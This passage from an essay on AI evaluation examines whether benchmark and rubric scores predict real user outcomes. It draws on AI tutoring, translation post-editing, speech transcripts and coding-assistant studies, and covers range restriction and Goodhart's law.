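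With 24 correlations, chance alone would produce about one significant result. This one also depends on a single system, IS-FBN. The correlation falls to about 0.02 without it, by our calculation from the published averages. The reading times of the other 14 systems differ no more than we would expect from noise, judging by Belz and Gatt's significance test, so there were almost no real differences for any score to predict.

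A developer who chose the system with the best human-likeness scores would still have chosen the one that was slowest for readers. The exception, IS-FBN, scored best on seven of the eight measures of human-likeness, but people took 1.84 seconds to read its descriptions, against an average of 1.34 for the other systems. They were also slowest to find the right picture when using its descriptions, though only by a narrow margin.

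### StudentBench

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) collected both expert judgements and learning results for a dozen AI tutors. The 2,383 participants were adults with a median age of 21. Each took a practice version of the maths ("quantitative") or verbal section of the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam, and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They spent the next hour working with an AI tutor by text chat, working with a human tutor by video call, or watching unrelated videos. They then took a second test with new questions and no help.

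| | Sessions | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning (highest AI gain) | 158 | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 159 | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 |
| Opus 5 | 153 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (lowest AI gain) | 168 | 12.1 | 9.7 to 14.5 |
| Human tutors | 140 | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
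| No tutoring | 190 | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

Together, the AI tutors did about as well as the human tutors. The difference was 0.58 points in the humans' favour (90 per cent confidence interval: AI tutors 2.18 points worse to 1.03 better), which passed an equivalence test with a margin of 4.09 points. That margin is generous, since human tutoring added only about 7 points to what students gained without tutoring, but the interval is more reassuring because it rules out a loss of more than about 2 points. The study did not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone.

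Several features of the study weaken this result. Handshake AI funded the work and recruited participants through its own platform. Each section had only nine human tutors, and some students took both sections, so the 140 sessions with human tutors were far from independent. The equivalence test had just 1.59 effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information is available to estimate the uncertainty. Leaving out the students who took both sections raised this to 7.44, and the result still held.

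No students spent the hour on GRE problems without a tutor, so practicing with a workbook might have produced some of the same gain. Students also took the final test right after the tutoring, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later.

#### Experts saw differences that the learning results did not

After the learning results were in, 51 experienced GRE tutors made 2,028 comparisons between pairs of AI-written lesson plans, including their practice problems, without knowing which model had written each one. Their preferences clearly separated most of the AI tutors, and the Opus models did especially well.

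Learning gains did not differ significantly among the 12 AI tutors (p = 0.755). Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning had the largest gain, but Opus 5 had the third smallest.

The trial may have been too noisy to show whether experts can recognise good teaching materials. Northcutt and colleagues did not estimate the reliability of the tutors' average gains, so we estimate it below from their published gains and confidence intervals.

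1. The 12 average gains have an SD of 1.33 points, so their variance is about 1.77.
2. Each average has a standard error of about 1.20 points, which is how far it would typically vary by chance if Northcutt and colleagues repeated the study. Noise therefore accounts for about 1.45 of the variance.
3. The remaining 0.32 is the estimated variance of the true gains, which gives an SD of about 0.6 points.
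4. The reliability of the averages is 0.32 / 1.77, or about 0.2.
5. Even a perfect predictor of the true gains would be expected to correlate with the measured ones at only about √0.2, or roughly 0.4.

The expert rankings cover 11 of these 12 tutors, and a correlation across 11 tutors must reach 0.60 to be statistically significant. A study this small would therefore usually find no significant link between the rankings and learning, even if the experts had ranked the tutors perfectly. The expert ratings have not been validated as a guide to learning, but these results do not show that they are useless.

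The estimate of reliability is rough because it comes from only 12 tutors. The true SD could be anywhere from zero to about 1.9 points, so the tutors may be almost identical or differ enough to matter. The p-value of 0.755 is also less decisive than it looks, because it includes a correction for making three such tests. Without the correction, it would be roughly 0.25.

The same problem affects a simpler score. Northcutt and colleagues used software to check every transcript for six signs of good tutoring, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. From their published percentages, we calculate a correlation of −0.04 between this score and the learning gains of the 12 AI tutors. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so higher scores could go with larger gains, smaller gains or neither. Human tutors showed fewer of the six signs than any AI tutor, but students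 learned about as much from them as from the AI tutors. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the human tutors were speaking and the software's rules may suit typed text better.

In the quantitative section, expert judgement did predict how often students disputed the answers to practice problems. Students did this less often with tutors whose practice problems the experts had preferred (a rank correlation of 0.71 across 12 tutors). The experts therefore seem to have noticed real faults, whether or not those faults affected learning.

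If the true differences are as small as estimated, raising the reliability to 0.8 would take about 18 times as many sessions, or 35,000 in total. Participants received $50 per session, so that would cost nearly $1.8 million. It would be much cheaper to include some tutors that are likely to be bad, such as one that often gets the maths wrong. If even that tutor's students learned as much as the others, that would be good reason to doubt that the experts' criteria matter for this test.

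A single average for each tutor may also hide differences between students. In the quantitative section, the differences among tutors varied with the topic and with students' starting level. Although no tutor was reliably best for any subgroup, a single ranking of tutors may still be the wrong thing to predict.

#### Reply speed

Tests on stored replies usually ignore how long the student waited. The wait depends on the whole system, including the hardware, the length of the reply and how much the developer lets the model reason before replying. In StudentBench, the typical wait ranged from 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro.

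In the quantitative section, students sent more messages to tutors that replied faster. Sending more messages was associated with solving more practice problems correctly, which was in turn associated with larger gains. None of these associations was significant in the verbal section.

The published figures suggest that faster replies added little to learning through extra messages and practice. Among quantitative students with the same tutor, replies that came 10 seconds sooner went with about 5.2 more messages. Every 10 extra messages went with 0.52 more correct practice problems, and every 10 extra correct problems went with 5.62 more points of learning. At those rates, 5.2 more messages correspond to about 0.27 more correct problems and only about 0.15 points of learning. Even that may not be an effect of speed, because students who are learning quickly tend to get more practice problems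 right however long they wait for replies. Across the 12 tutors, reply time did not correlate with learning gains, and the slowest tutor had the second-highest gain.

An evaluator could test the effect of speed directly by giving everyone the same tutor and delaying its replies to a randomly chosen half. Until someone does this, it makes sense to report reply time beside a tutor's quality score, but not to treat a fast tutor as a better one.

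### When scores did predict outcomes

Machine translation provides one of the clearest cases of a model score predicting an outcome for users. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) trained nine English-to-Spanish systems, each on half as much data as the one before, and had nine professional translators correct the output. The systems' BLEU scores ranged from 24.9 to 30.4. For each extra BLEU point, translators spent 0.16 fewer seconds per word, a saving of 3 to 4 per cent. BLEU accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the systems' average editing times (a correlation of −0.91).

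The link was easier to see because all nine translators worked on roughly equal amounts of every system's output. The translators' averages ranged from 2.9 to 6.4 seconds per word, while the systems' averages ranged only from 4.1 to 5.0. If fast translators had happened to get the worst systems, higher BLEU scores might have appeared to predict slower work. Koehn and Germann (2014), in *The Impact of Machine Translation Quality on Human Post-editing*, likewise found that the choice among four systems changed productivity by about 20 per cent, but that people differed even more.

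In speech recognition, too, a model score has predicted how well users do. Munteanu, Penn and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring the acceptable word error rate of machine-generated webcast transcripts*, built a system that could produce a transcript with any chosen share of wrong words. People used these transcripts to answer questions about recorded lectures, and their performance fell in a straight line as the error rate rose. Munteanu and colleagues judged transcripts acceptable if no more than 25 per cent of the words were wrong. A threshold like this is more useful to a developer than a correlation, because it shows how low the error rate must be for users to manage.

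Newer language models also show a link between model quality and user outcomes. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no AI. The study compared translators' performance with their model's training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, which is a rough guide to its quality. For each tenfold increase in training compute, translators worked 12.3 per cent faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations.

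The evidence from programming is more mixed. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 people write code either with one of several models or without AI. The models below are listed from weakest to strongest on standard coding benchmarks.

| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time per task (average without AI: 400 seconds) | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds | −60 seconds |
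| Automatic suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% | – |

The model that didn't help users also had the lowest benchmark scores. Among the other three, a higher score made little difference to how much the model helped. In chat, GPT-3.5 scored 85 per cent higher than CodeLlama-34b on one benchmark, but its users were only 8 per cent faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o is harder to compare because Mozannar and colleagues tested it later, with separately recruited people. Benchmark scores still predicted outcomes better than acceptance rates, which were lowest for CodeLlama-34b even though it saved people time.

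In all these successes, the systems differed a lot in quality, often because the researchers had deliberately made some of them worse. The scores also counted errors that directly made more work for users, such as a wrong word that a translator had to fix or a line of code that didn't run. A tutor's rubric score is less directly connected to the outcome, because the student still has to learn from the tutor's reply.

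### Good systems are harder to rank

A score that separates good systems from bad ones may be little help in choosing among the good ones, a problem statisticians call range restriction. Suppose a rubric score correlates at 0.7 with learning across all the tutors on the market. If the scores of a school's shortlisted tutors vary only a third as much, the correlation among those tutors falls to about 0.31.

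In the translation study, for example, the correlation between BLEU and editing time was −0.91 across all systems, but we calculate that it was about −0.59 among the five best. Output from the system with the second-highest BLEU score took longer to edit than output from the systems ranked third and fifth. StudentBench probably has the same problem, since all its tutors used capable recent models.

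Because a shortlist has a restricted range of scores, a weak correlation within it doesn't make the score useless. Selecting by score may already have kept bad tutors off the list.

### A link may not hold for other models or users

Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, repeated the translation test with 13 neural systems, the newer type that had replaced the kind used in the 2016 study. Translators working from English into Czech made fewer changes to the text when systems had higher BLEU scores, but they were not clearly faster. Across all 13 systems, each extra BLEU point was associated with an increase of 0.044 seconds per word.

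This could be a real difference between the two types of system. Neural translations tend to read smoothly even when they are wrong, so an editor may spend longer looking for mistakes and then change only a few words.

But the new study was also noisier, and it doesn't clearly contradict the old one. Each system's eight documents went to eight of the 15 editors, so a system's average depended heavily on which editors it got. The systems' times ranged from about 6 to 12 seconds per word. Given this spread, we estimate a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 seconds saved per BLEU point to about 0.4 seconds added, which easily includes the earlier saving of 0.16 seconds. An agency choosing a neural system today should therefore not rely on the 2016 figure, but it has no good evidence that the link between BLEU and editing time has disappeared.

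A link can also hold for one outcome and fail for another. In a later paper with the same main title, Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, studied more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by 8 per cent. For quality, Merali looked at analytical tasks, which experts graded out of 7:

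- People without AI averaged 3.5.
- The models alone gained about half a point with each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best ones scored above 6.
- People using the models averaged about 4.3, however good the model was.

The strongest models earned much higher grades working alone, but people who used them didn't produce better reports. Merali concludes that people made the best models' work worse. Alternatively, people may never have received work that good because they told the model only part of the task, as ChatBench's users often did. In either case, the model-alone grades didn't predict the quality of people's work, so a firm that chose a model by those grades would not have gotten better reports. Newer models did help people finish sooner.

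In the translation study, grades did rise with better models. One possible reason the results differ from the consultants' is that a translator gives the model the complete source text, while a consultant has to explain the problem. The gains from better models were also four times larger for less skilled translators, so an agency that validated a score on beginners would overestimate how much a better model helps its experts.

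### Aiming at the score

A validated score can also stop predicting the outcome once developers try to raise it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

Suppose teachers' ratings of the essay tool's comments depend equally on how well a comment explains the problem and how polished it sounds, but students learn only from the explanations. Across the tools already on sale, the two qualities vary independently and by the same amount. The ratings then correlate with learning at 0.71, which is good for a surrogate. On average, a tool rated 2 points higher than another has explanations 1 point better.

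A developer now trains the model to get higher ratings. Polish is easier to improve than the explanations, so a 2-point rise in the rating consists of 1.8 points from polish and 0.2 from better explanations. Based on the older tools, the developer would expect the explanations students get to improve five times as much as they actually do. The original validation was sound, but it used tools that nobody had trained to get higher ratings from these raters.

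Using a score to choose among finished tools is less risky than training on it. If a school picks the highest-rated of ten existing tools, it should expect a smaller advantage in learning than in ratings, but the previously measured relationship between ratings and learning still gives a fair estimate of that advantage. Training on the score can produce kinds of output that the tools used to validate it did not, so that relationship may no longer hold.

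The programming study shows how a developer could make this mistake. Mozannar and colleagues suggest using their records to train models whose suggestions programmers are more likely to accept, but in their own results, acceptance rates did not track the time people saved. The length of time accepted suggestions stayed in the code agreed better with the time savings. It would probably be a safer target, although developers could learn to exploit that measure too.

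Developers can limit the damage by keeping some measures out of training. If teachers' ratings rise sharply but students do no better on a separate test of correcting the same error in a new sentence, the ratings have probably stopped working as a surrogate. A new trial with users is most worthwhile when a version scores well above every system in the original validation, because the old data include no comparable system.
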